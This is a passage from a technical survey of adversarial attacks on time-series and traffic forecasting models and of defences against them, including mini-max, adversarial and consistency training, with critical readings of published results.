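Liu, Park and colleagues first build a simple attack that runs PGD on all the series, adds up the absolute changes to each one, keeps the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals and restores the rest. PGD computes each change assuming the others stay in place, and the attack does not adjust the remaining changes after restoring the other series, so stronger attacks exist within the same limits.

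Their second attack replaces the search with a generator, a trainable component that outputs random disturbances. For each of the $d$ series, it either does nothing or adds a draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the history. The probability of disturbing series $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{\kappa\,\sqrt{\gamma_i}}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\sum_j\gamma_j}},$$

where the $\gamma_i$ are trainable numbers that express a preference for some series over others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these probabilities add up to at most $\kappa$. The limit therefore holds on average, and a single draw can disturb more than $\kappa$ series.

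The *mini-max defence* trains this generator and the forecaster against each other, alternating between two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed and adjust the generator to increase the squared error of forecasts made from disturbed histories.
2. Hold the generator fixed and adjust the forecaster to make the true future more likely, given the disturbed histories.

Unlike PGD, the generator uses what it learned from earlier windows and produces a disturbance in one pass. The series an attacker will target and the number the attacker can reach are unknown during training, so the generator may disturb any series, and Liu, Park and colleagues set $\kappa=5$ throughout.

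They tested the defence on DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that forecasts ten series jointly, with 96 hours of history and a 24-hour horizon. The attacker could change each reading by up to half the largest reading in the history, and tried to halve or double the forecast at the end of the horizon. The table gives the quantile loss averaged over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and scaled by the size of the true values, so a forecaster that always predicts zero scores 1. The smoothing column combines noise training with smoothing at prediction time.

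| Data and attack | Limit on series altered | No defence | Noise training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, simple attack | 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| | 1 | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| | 5 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.169 |
| | 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, generator attack | 0 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| | 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
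| | 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| | 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

On the Traffic dataset, the mini-max model's error hardly changes with the number of series the attacker alters. When the attacker may alter up to nine series, that error is less than half the undefended model's. Two of the ten series are targets, so this limit lets the attacker alter all eight others. Noise training is much simpler than mini-max training, and it does better when the attacker alters one series or none.

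On the Electricity dataset, all three defences did worse than no defence when the attacker altered one series. The error bars range from 0.09 to 0.15, so the mini-max model's deficit of 0.06 could be chance, but noise training's deficit of 0.16 is less likely to be. With three series altered, the mini-max model was the worst of the four models. It was clearly the best with five or more, perhaps because it had trained against a generator that disturbed up to five series on average. In this test, the mini-max model would not have helped an operator who expected an attacker to reach only one or two meters.

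The mini-max defence raised the clean loss on daily page views of Wikipedia articles from 0.165 to 0.233, whereas noise training lowered it to 0.087. The mini-max model's loss was lower under a simple attack on three series, at 0.147, than with no attack.

The results also depend on the error measure. Under the simple attack on nine Electricity series, the mini-max model had a lower quantile loss than the undefended one (0.750 against 0.828) but a higher average relative error (125% against 101%). Relative error gives hours of low and high consumption equal weight, and quantile loss does not, so the defence may have helped mainly when consumption was high. On New York taxi rides, the mini-max defence had the lowest loss under every simple attack, but even its clean loss was 1.04, worse than always predicting zero, so this dataset provides little evidence about any of the defences.

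The gains also depended on the forecaster. Liu, Park and colleagues repeated the Traffic test with Informer, which outputs a single forecast instead of a distribution. At a 24-hour horizon with a limit of nine series, the MSE was 1.31 with no defence, 0.83 with noise training, 0.81 with smoothing and 2.18 with mini-max. Mini-max was also the worst at every other attack size. At a 168-hour horizon, it was narrowly the best at a limit of nine (1.18 against 1.21 with no defence) but the worst at most smaller limits. Part of the difference between forecasters may arise because DeepVAR can widen its forecast range when the history looks suspicious and Informer cannot, though the experiment does not test this.

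An attack computed on DeepAR, a single-series model, transferred poorly to DeepVAR, which forecasts many series together. Altering one customer's history to mislead DeepAR raised DeepVAR's loss on another customer's forecast from 0.288 to 0.322, while an attack computed on DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390. Training DeepVAR on examples computed on a single-series model would therefore expose it to weaker attacks than it could face.

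*ARTA* (2026) applies a similar scheme to anomaly detection. A generator learns which few parts of a history to mask, and a detector trains to stay stable under the masks. The detector first trains alone for a few passes to keep the joint training steady. This step would be easy to copy in forecasting.

### Choosing sensors on a road network

Road networks have hundreds of sensors, and traffic forecasters usually link them with a graph neural network, which updates each sensor's internal state from the states of its neighbours. A false reading at one sensor can therefore affect the forecasts for others. In the extreme case, *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) alters only the most sensitive sensor, which an attacker might do by driving past it or faking its network messages.

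Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, choose which sensors to attack by saliency. They compute the gradient of the forecast error with respect to each sensor's readings, average it over a batch of windows, and attack the sensors where it is largest. On PEMS-BAY, which records speeds at 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, altering the readings of 10% of the sensors raised the MAE over the whole network from 1.98 to 6.13 miles per hour. Forecasts for unaltered neighbouring sensors lost up to 47% of their accuracy. The same attack on randomly chosen sensors raised the network MAE to 5.90, so choosing sensors by saliency contributed little.

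They also prove that the squared change in the network's final layer grows at most in proportion to the number of altered sensors and to the square of the budget. This limit also allows exponential growth with the number of layers, at a rate that depends on how many neighbours the best-connected sensor has. The actual change may be far smaller, but the limit shows why a deep network with densely linked sensors is harder to protect.

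Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, used such attacks for training. With the test attack held constant, the forecaster did better when training disturbed fewer sensors, although they had expected that disturbing more would protect more of the network. The training loss swung up and down when they disturbed a random 80% of sensors at each step, and was much steadier at 10%. Choosing the sensors at random each time also worked better than always disturbing the best-connected ones, which leaves the model untrained against attacks on the others.

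Liu, Zhang and Liu attribute the poor result at 80% to overfitting, in which the model specialises in the sensors disturbed during training. An unstable training loss is weak evidence for this, because overfitting shows up as a gap between training and test error. The ten-sensor example suggests another cause. When the attack reaches most of the sensors, few undisturbed readings are left to correct the false ones, and the safest response is for the model to rely less on the history altogether. Both explanations could be true, and the published results do not distinguish between them.

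Even 10% leaves about $10^{44}$ ways to choose 32 of 325 sensors. Reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT), the method that Liu, Zhang and Liu propose, trains a second network, called the policy, to make the choice:

1. The policy reads the recent histories of all sensors and picks sensors one at a time, taking its earlier picks into account, until it has 10% of them.
2. The training procedure adds random noise to the readings of those sensors and measures the forecast error.
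3. It does the same for sensors picked by the saliency rule. The policy's reward is the first error minus the second.
4. It adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded choices more likely.
5. After several rounds of this, it attacks the chosen sensors with PGD and updates the forecaster.

The reward is a difference because the forecaster becomes more robust during training, so a reward based on raw error would fall even if the policy's choices were no worse. Using noise in the second step saves compute, but the sensors that matter most under random noise may not be the ones that matter most under attack. Once the policy is trained, RDAT freezes it and trains the final forecaster on its choices, with an added penalty that keeps forecasts close to those of the model from the previous pass through the data.

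### What the learned choice adds

The attack budget in these tests is 0.5 on data scaled from 0 to 1. If the recorded speeds run from 0 to 80 miles per hour, the attacker can make free-flowing traffic at 70 look like a jam at 30. Such changes are much larger than the barely visible ones used in research on image attacks.

The disturbance affected 10% of the sensors in training and 20% in testing. The table gives the MAE over five runs, averaged over the whole sensor network, for Graph WaveNet, a widely used traffic forecaster. PEMS-D4 counts vehicles per five minutes at 307 sensors. The ordinary adversarial training in the table also disturbs randomly chosen sensors.

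| Data | Training | No attack | Random sensors | Saliency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | Ordinary | 1.78 | 6.42 | 7.82 |
| | Adversarial, random sensors | 1.89 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| | Adversarial, saliency | 1.94 | 2.19 | 2.23 |
| | RDAT | 1.80 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| PEMS-D4 | Ordinary | 22.4 | 84.8 | 106.2 |
| | Adversarial, random sensors | 23.7 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| | Adversarial, saliency | 24.7 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
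| | RDAT | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.5 |

Adversarial training on randomly chosen sensors achieves 98% of RDAT's improvement under the saliency attack on PEMS-BAY and 99% on PEMS-D4. On both datasets, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation across runs of training with random sensors. RDAT's error on clean data is almost the same as the undefended model's on PEMS-BAY, but 9% higher on PEMS-D4.

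RDAT increased clean error more with two older forecasters on PEMS-D4, raising MAE from 27.3 to 35.0 for ASTGCN and from 27.9 to 34.3 for STGCN. Under the saliency attack, RDAT did slightly worse than random selection on ASTGCN (71.8 against 69.6) and better on STGCN (45.0 against 50.6), where the standard deviations were about 10. Someone hardening a traffic forecaster could reasonably start with random sensor selection and add a learned policy only if a test on their own network shows a gain.

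There is little evidence that adversarial training helps forecasting models for road networks cope with ordinary data faults. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) added it to a new forecaster and found a slight improvement under random noise, but the results with missing data were too close to show a benefit.

### Rare events

Selecting by saliency can work badly when most of the data are zeros. *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts of traffic accidents, where most places have none in any given period. Gradients are weaker in the places that do have accidents, so the saliency rule mostly picks places without them, and the forecaster gets little adversarial training on the places with accidents. The table gives accident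 recall, the percentage of places with accidents that the model identifies.

| Training | New York, no attack | New York, attack | Chicago, no attack | Chicago, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.0 | 27.4 | 19.3 | 16.2 |
| Adversarial, saliency | 31.9 | 31.0 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Reweighted selection | 34.0 | 34.0 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

In New York, standard adversarial training finds more accidents on average only if the model is under attack more than about 37% of the time. Bai and colleagues propose MinGRE, which learns to give more weight to the gradients in places with accidents. It removes the drop in performance on clean data and appears to remove the effect of the attack as well.

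The second result deserves suspicion because MinGRE also replaces the squared-error loss with one based on the negative binomial distribution, which suits counts with many zeros. On the Chicago data, the gap in recall between quiet places and places with accidents was also the same on clean data and under all four attacks for a model with ordinary training and a negative binomial loss. The new loss may have left the attacks without a useful gradient, in which case a different attack could still succeed.

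### False congestion

RDAT's tests average the error over the whole network, but an attacker may care about only one route. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, attacked a connected stretch of five sensors on PEMS-BAY with a conventional budget and raised Graph WaveNet's MAE there from 1.9 to 6.1 miles per hour. Averaged over all 325 sensors, that increase adds less than 0.1 miles per hour to the network's MAE.

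Zhang then dropped the limit on the size of the change and made the false readings look like real congestion. The attack lowers the reported speeds on the five sensors and their immediate neighbours, with a penalty for readings that disagree with nearby sensors or change abruptly. The table gives the MAE on the attacked stretch for two of the five forecasters, in miles per hour for PEMS-BAY and METR-LA (Los Angeles) and in vehicles per five minutes for PEMS-D4.

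| Forecaster and data | No defence | RDAT | Trained on false congestion | With detector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STTN, PEMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |

RDAT did worse than no defence in 5 of the 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset. With STTN, an attention-based forecaster, it halved the error on PEMS-BAY, and on PEMS-D4 it beat the model trained on the attack itself. Zhang calls RDAT "nearly useless" against this attack, which is fair for Graph WaveNet but too strong overall.

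Training on false congestion works much better on most combinations, but only against attacks close to the one used in training. With STGCN on PEMS-BAY, when the attacker controlled the stretch and its immediate neighbours, as in training, the error was 13.7, compared with 47.3 for the undefended model. The defended model's error rose to 25.6 when the attacker reached one link further along the roads, and to 34.8 when the attacker reached two links further.

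The last column shows the results of adding a detector to the hardened forecaster, whose weights stay frozen. The detector scores each sensor by how far its readings depart from those upstream and downstream and by how unnaturally they change over time. The forecaster receives this score as an extra input and can rely less on suspicious sensors. The detector lowered the error in 13 of the 15 combinations, and Zhang reports almost no loss of accuracy on clean data.

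In one case from PEMS-BAY, the true speed was 68 miles per hour and the false readings showed 59. The undefended model forecast 31, the model trained on false congestion forecast 54, and the version with the detector forecast 60. The detector flagged none of the slowest quarter of the undisturbed inputs. The neighbouring sensors serve the same purpose as the second sensor in Klymenko's experiments, but they stop helping once the attacker controls them too. The detector's error on STGCN also rose from 12.6 to 32.8 as the attack widened.

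### Fewer links between series

A designer can also leave fewer paths for an attack or fault to take. *What If We Let Forecasting Forget?* (2026) proposes a forecaster that keeps only a few links between series. In tests with noise added to some of the series, it linked to the noisy ones less often than a model with randomly chosen links or one that linked everything. These tests measure which links the model keeps, and a few bad links could still do harm if the forecast relied on them heavily.

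Capping the influence of the other series limits an attack through them more firmly. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* includes a forecaster that starts from a frozen channel-independent forecast and lets the other series add only a bounded correction. If the correction can't exceed 5 megawatts in either direction, altering the other series can move the forecast by at most 10 megawatts, however many series the attacker controls. The same cap limits how much the other series can improve the forecast when there is no attack.

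## Penalising forecasts that change when the input is disturbed

A cap on how far other series can move a forecast has to be built into the network. Consistency regularisation pursues the same aim through the training loss, so it works with any forecaster. For each training window, the procedure makes a disturbed copy $x'$ of the history $x$, forecasts from both, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(x')-f_\theta(x)\big\|^2 .$$

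The first term is the ordinary error on the clean history. The second is the penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Forecasting twice per window roughly doubles the training compute.

The squared distance suits a model that outputs one value per step. For a model that outputs a distribution, Yoon and colleagues measure how far the forecast moves with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two forecasts. They use this distance to define robustness, but did not train on it. Under their definition, a model is robust if a small enough disturbance moves its forecast distribution at every step by less than a set amount.

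### Penalty weight and collapse

With squared loss, the error on a disturbed history splits into three parts:

$$\big(f(x')-y\big)^2=\big(f(x)-y\big)^2+\big(f(x')-f(x)\big)^2+2\big(f(x)-y\big)\big(f(x')-f(x)\big).$$

Noise training minimises the left side. The first two terms on the right are the consistency loss with $\lambda=1$. For a linear forecaster and noise with mean zero, the last term averages to zero, so noise training and consistency training are equivalent. In a network, the last term produces the curvature effect found earlier, when noise was derived as a penalty.

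For the one-weight forecaster and noise of variance 0.25, the consistency loss is $(0.9-w)^2+0.19+0.25\,\lambda w^2$, and the best forecaster weight is $0.9/(1+0.25\lambda)$.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Forecaster weight $w$ | Clean MSE | MSE under noise | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
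| Very large | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A penalty weight of 1 gives the same forecaster as noise training. A weight of 4 doubles the clean error and makes the forecaster worse than the unhardened one both with and without noise, even though noise degrades it very little. With a very large weight, the forecaster predicts the series mean whatever the history, so its forecasts are perfectly consistent but useless.

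With reversible instance normalisation, the collapsed forecast repeats the average of the history. This is harder to notice than a forecast that is the same for every input, because it still follows the level of the series.

For a linear forecaster, only the product of $\lambda$ and the noise variance matters, so a penalty weight of 4 with variance 0.25 is the same as noise training with variance 1. In a network, the size of the noise also determines which features of the forecast function the penalty acts on. Take the jagged function from the discussion of smoothing, $0.9x+0.1\sin(20x)$. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the ripple accounts for about half the penalty. With 0.5, it accounts for about 5%, and almost all the rest comes from the useful slope of 0.9. A small disturbance with a large penalty weight can therefore remove the ripple while reducing the slope only slightly. Noise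 training has no separate weight, so its effect can be strengthened only by using larger noise. A separate weight also helps with faults of a fixed size, such as a dead sensor, because raising $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty when the disturbance itself can't be made larger.

The penalty's other advantage over noise training is that it doesn't need the actual future values. With a 96-step horizon, the 96 most recent histories do not yet have complete futures, but the penalty can still use them. It can also use a newly connected customer's readings before the first horizon has passed. None of the forecasting experiments described below tests this advantage.

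### Worst-case disturbances

The disturbed copy can come from a search instead of a random draw. The model for this is TRADES, a 2019 method for image classifiers. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives its objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The search for $\delta$ usually takes ten PGD steps. Unlike adversarial training, TRADES keeps the ordinary error on clean inputs and separately penalises the largest movement.

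If a forecaster outputs a normal distribution with fixed variance $s^2$, the divergence equals the squared distance between the two forecasts divided by $2s^2$. The ordinary loss has the same factor of $1/(2s^2)$, so $\beta$ plays the role of $\lambda$. The value recommended for CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset of small photographs, is $\beta=6$, which can be far too strong for a forecaster. In the one-weight example with a budget of 0.5, it would shrink the forecaster's weight to 0.36 and raise the clean MSE from 0.19 to 0.48. The worst-case MSE would be 0.71, the same as without a defence.

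A random and a worst-case disturbance of the same size give the same penalty when the input is a single reading, but very different penalties when there are many readings. For the forecaster that averages 96 readings, the worst-case penalty is 96 times the random-noise penalty, because an attacker can push every reading in the same direction. The worst-case penalty therefore also covers the miscalibrated sensor that noise training leaves out, unless the model uses reversible instance normalisation.

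Liu, Zhang and Liu included TRADES in their tests on road traffic. The table compares its MAE over five runs with that of ordinary adversarial training. Both methods disturbed randomly chosen sensors during training.

| Forecaster and data | No attack, adversarial training | No attack, TRADES | Saliency attack, adversarial training | Saliency attack, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.89 | 1.82 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
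| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-D4 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 28.1 | 37.2 |
| ASTGCN, PEMS-D4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 69.6 | 81.2 |
| STGCN, PEMS-D4 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.6 | 76.4 |

With Graph WaveNet, TRADES kept the clean error close to that of the undefended model but lost much of the protection. Ordinary adversarial training has a lower average error than TRADES once attacks occur more than about 8% of the time on PEMS-BAY, or 14% on PEMS-D4. With the two older forecasters, TRADES was worse both with and without an attack. The difference in clean error on PEMS-BAY is also less than half the standard deviation between runs.

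These results are weak evidence of the best that TRADES can do in forecasting. Its penalty weight sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, and Liu, Zhang and Liu do not report the weight they used. A larger one might have given more protection but a higher clean error. They also cite a different 2019 paper for the method, on defending against several kinds of attack at once, so it is unclear exactly which objective they ran.

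### Protecting the trend and the daily cycle

A worst-case search can find disturbances that erase real information. If the disturbed copy has lost its daily cycle, a penalty on the change in the forecast teaches the network to ignore the cycle. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, restrict the search to prevent this. They adapt foundation models, which are large forecasters pre-trained on many datasets, to one new dataset at a time:

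1. Arrange short stretches of the history as the columns of a matrix, and use singular value decomposition to split it into patterns ranked by strength. The strongest usually hold the trend and the seasonal cycles, and the weakest hold mostly noise.
2. Freeze the forecaster and train a small network, the generator, to produce disturbances that move its forecasts as far as possible. Keep only the part of each disturbance that lies in the patterns of middling strength.
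3. Freeze the generator and fine-tune the forecaster on the ordinary error plus the consistency penalty.

The table gives the MSE on undisturbed test data for one foundation model, UniTS, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. The last column averages the results over the four datasets.

| Disturbance in the penalty | Transformer h1 | Transformer m1 | Exchange rates | Tree sap flow | Average |
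|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.523 | 0.448 |
| Random | 0.431 | 0.389 | 0.386 | 0.521 | 0.432 |
| Worst-case, unrestricted | 0.455 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.554 | 0.441 |
| Worst-case, middle patterns only | 0.427 | 0.382 | 0.360 | 0.517 | 0.422 |

Random disturbances gave about 60% of the gain that Tang and colleagues got from their full search, though they call the gain from random disturbances marginal. The unrestricted search raised the error on two of the four datasets. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they removed their method's protection for the strongest patterns.

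The best penalty weight in their test was 5, and weights of 10 and 15 did almost as well. The one-weight forecaster would lose most of its accuracy with penalties that large. The restriction probably explains the difference, since a forecast that ignores the middling patterns can still follow the trend and seasonality.

Tang and colleagues also worry about forecasts that flatten towards the average, which they call the mean-prediction trap. They blame it on fine-tuning with data unlike the pre-training data, but a consistency penalty also pushes forecasts towards the average. To counter it, they take the most volatile windows, combine the trend of one with the seasonal part of another, and train the model to reproduce the matching parts of the two true futures. Adding this to the penalty lowered the average MSE from 0.422 to 0.417.

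These figures all measure accuracy on clean histories, so they show that the penalty can reduce overfitting. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models forecast better from faulty data. Their generator also trains against the model as it was before fine-tuning, so it may miss weaknesses that develop later.

### Penalties on internal representations

Some methods compare the network's internal representations of the original and disturbed histories instead of its forecasts. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, penalising the mean squared distance between the two representations. Their model forecasts 24 steps from the previous 24, with 20% to 70% of the past readings missing. To make the disturbed copy, they hide a further 10% of the time points and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of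 1 to the remaining readings. On standardised data, this noise has the same standard deviation as the signal, though they describe it as minor fluctuations.

A network can reduce this kind of penalty by shrinking its representation, without making its forecasts any less sensitive to the input. Suppose the one-weight forecaster has two stages, an encoder that computes $z=ux$ and an output layer that returns $vz$. The forecast depends only on the product $uv$, but the penalty is $0.25\,\lambda u^2$. With $u=0.09$ and $v=10$, the overall weight is still 0.9, but the penalty is a hundred times smaller than with $u=0.9$ and $v=1$. Fixing the scale of the representation prevents this. The model from Yang and colleagues includes a term that favours a fixed scale, but the term's default weight is only $10^{-6}$.

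To test the penalty, they trained the model with and without it. The table gives the resulting reduction in MAE.

| Data | 20% missing | 40% missing | 60% missing | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer h1 | 7% | 8% | 21% | 28% |
| Electricity | 25% | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| Los Angeles traffic | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Bay Area traffic | 13% | 4% | 5% | 15% |

The penalty helped in every case. Yang and colleagues introduced it to stabilise training when many readings are missing, but on the electricity and Los Angeles data it helped most when few readings were missing.

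The largest gains are the least certain, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In a test of the penalty weight on the h1 data, the default weight gave MAEs of 0.237, 0.274, 0.337 and 0.403 at the four missing rates. These nearly match the ablation's figures for the model without the penalty (0.237, 0.274, 0.338 and 0.402), not those for the full model (0.220, 0.251, 0.267 and 0.288). As the weight varied from 0.1 to 5, the MAE at 70% missing stayed between 0.400 and 0.410. If the weight test is right, the penalty had almost no effect on this dataset.

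### Letting the forecast move when the future moves

All the penalties so far assume that the true future stays the same, so they also teach the model to discount real changes. Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, try to avoid this by making two kinds of altered window. In one, an artificial surge affects only the history and the future stays as it was. In the other, the surge starts near the end of the history and continues into the future, which changes too. Their penalty is

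$$\big|\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z')-\mathrm{sim}(y,y')\,\big| ,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the representations of the original and altered histories, $y$ and $y'$ are the two true futures, and sim measures how alike two items are relative to the other windows in the batch. The representation should therefore change about as much as the future does. This penalty needs a known future, so it gives up one of the advantages of the plain version.

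The tests covered six forecasters of daily withdrawals from 1,323 cash machines. When a surge continued into the future, the penalty lowered the MAE of five forecasters by 1% to 7% and left the sixth unchanged. When the surge affected only the history, the change in MAE ranged from a 3% decrease to a 2% increase. Without surges, the error barely changed except for Autoformer and Informer, where it fell by 5% and 2%. In a test with 15 runs on the h1 data, the penalty lowered iTransformer's MAE from 0.323 to 0.293 under continuing surges and from 0.242 to 0.236 under surges in the history alone, but raised it from 0.225 to 0.229 without surges.

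Ekstrand and colleagues build surges that are easier to tell apart than those met in practice. Surges that should not affect the forecast always start in the first half of the history, and surges that should affect it always start in the last 5% to 15%. With a 128-day history, a network can separate them by whether they began more than two months ago or within the last three weeks. It would then mistake a meter that started to fail last week for a real change. As Klymenko proved for single series, the readings alone may not be enough to tell the two apart.

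The training also did not carry over to a different kind of disturbance. When isolated Gaussian spikes affected 30% of the readings in road-traffic data, the method's MAE was 1.06, compared with 0.79 for RobustTSF, which was designed for isolated errors.

### A teacher from the previous pass

RDAT, the traffic defence that learns which sensors to disturb, also contains a consistency penalty. The disturbed sensors change all the time, and Liu, Zhang and Liu argue that the forecaster can lose the resistance it learned against earlier attacks. They therefore keep a copy of the model from the previous pass through the data, called the teacher, and minimise

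$$\big\|f_\theta(x')-y\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|f_\theta(x')-f_{\text{prev}}(x)\big\|^2 ,\qquad \alpha=0.4 .$$

In self-distillation, the teacher forecasts from the clean history and the current model forecasts from the attacked one. The teacher's weights are fixed during each pass, so the current model cannot reduce the penalty by changing the clean forecast.

A fixed teacher slows the loss of sensitivity but does not prevent it. In the one-weight example, with random noise of variance 0.25 in place of the attack, the first pass has no teacher and gives a weight of 0.72. If each pass trains to its optimum, the second gives 0.68 and the third gives 0.67, where the weight settles. A plain consistency loss with $\lambda=1.4$ also gives 0.67, because noise training already acts like a consistency loss with $\lambda=1$ and the teacher term adds its weight of 0.4.

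Liu, Zhang and Liu report that self-distillation mainly improved stability in their ablation, reducing the standard deviation of the error between runs by 60% on PEMS-BAY and 27% on PEMS-D4. (They write that the deviation fell when they removed self-distillation, but the surrounding argument makes clear that they meant the opposite.) With five runs per setting, neither reduction would be significant at the 5% level in a standard test for a difference in variance, although the 60% reduction comes close.

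### How few studies isolate the penalty

The RDAT ablation removes the penalty but keeps the attacked histories. The other three studies use the disturbed copies only inside the penalty, so their ablations compare training with the penalty to training with no defence. The gain in those studies could come from the penalty itself or simply from training on disturbed data, which noise training does with much less computation. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the combined effect of the two.

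Separating the two would require a third model, trained on the same disturbed histories with the true future as the target. Ekstrand and colleagues came closest to this when they fine-tuned a forecaster on continuing surges. It had a lower MAE under such surges than the model with the penalty (0.289 against 0.357), but its clean MAE was more than twice as high (0.504 against 0.231). They did not try a mixture of clean and altered windows, which might have kept most of the accuracy on both.

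There is little research on any kind of regularisation in forecasting. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) searched the Scopus database for ten well-known regularisation methods and found 710 papers on time series forecasting from 1990 to 2024, compared with 12,704 on image classification. Forecasting is a smaller field, but these papers also make up a smaller share of its research, about 4% compared with 11% for image classification.

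### Agreement between successive forecasts

Forecasts that are updated daily can be inconsistent in another way, as when Tuesday's forecast for Friday differs from Monday's. According to *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* (2024), such revisions can leave a supplier with excess stock or force it to pay for rushed production. The paper builds on a 2023 method that adds a term to the training loss for the gap between the new forecast and an older one for the same period. That term has a weight between 0 and 1, which the 2024 paper adjusts during training.

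This penalty needs no artificial disturbance, because the newly arrived readings play that role. In the running example, let the forecaster predict $x_{t+2}$ twice, first as $v\,x_t$ and a step later as $w\,x_{t+1}$. The average squared revision is

$$(0.9w-v)^2+0.19\,w^2 .$$

The best weights for accuracy are $w=0.9$ and $v=0.81$. They make the first term zero, but the second is 0.154 because the new reading contains an unpredictable shock. Adding the squared revision to the two squared errors, with a penalty weight of 1, changes the best weights to $w=0.79$ and $v=0.76$. The mean squared revision falls by 21% because the forecast now underreacts to real new information, and the one-step MSE rises by 6%, from 0.190 to 0.202.

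*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a score that combines accuracy and stability. The paper notes as a limitation that the score penalises a revision that improves the forecast as much as one that does not. It treats stability mainly as a way to choose between forecasts of similar accuracy.

Keeping successive forecasts stable also protects only partly against faults. With the smaller weight, a false reading moves the new forecast less when it first arrives. But if a sensor stays frozen for days, Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts both use the same flat line, so they can agree closely and both be wrong.

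Published results suggest that moderate penalties of this kind reduce accuracy only slightly. Most of these results concern single-value forecasts, as *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) points out. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) extends the idea to a network that outputs a full set of quantiles, and reports much more stable forecasts with only a marginal loss of quality.

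A simpler alternative is to blend the new forecast with the previous one after training. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) recommends this because it works with any model, uses the forecasts that planners actually received, and lets them change the trade-off without retraining. Its blended forecasts were often more accurate and more stable than the originals. In the running example, giving the older forecast an 11% share cuts revisions by the same 21% as the penalty but raises the one-step MSE only to 0.192. The older forecast brings in the previous reading, which the one-weight forecaster does not take as input. A network that takes both the current and previous readings could learn the blend.

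The paper on quantile forecasts also found that post-processing could reduce forecast quality less than the paper's built-in penalty did. The penalty's remaining advantage is that the operator doesn't need an extra step each time the system issues a forecast.

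## How strong to make the defence

An engineer sets the strength of noise training through the noise variance, of adversarial training through the budget, and of consistency regularisation through the penalty weight. In the one-weight example, raising any of these settings shrinks the forecaster's weight further below 0.9. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how large and how frequent the disturbances are, and an engineer rarely knows either precisely.

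### Too weak and too strong

Suppose the deployed sensor adds noise of variance 0.25 to every reading. Training with noise of variance $v$ gives the weight $0.9/(1+v)$. The last column of the table shows the forecast after a correct reading of 3, when the next value averages 2.7.

| Training noise variance | Weight | Clean MSE | MSE under noise | Forecast after a true 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.393 | 2.70 |
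| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.197 | 0.364 | 2.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.393 | 0.443 | 1.35 |

Forecast error on noisy histories is lowest when the training noise matches the real noise. Training with noise of variance 1 gives a higher error than no defence, whether or not the history is noisy.

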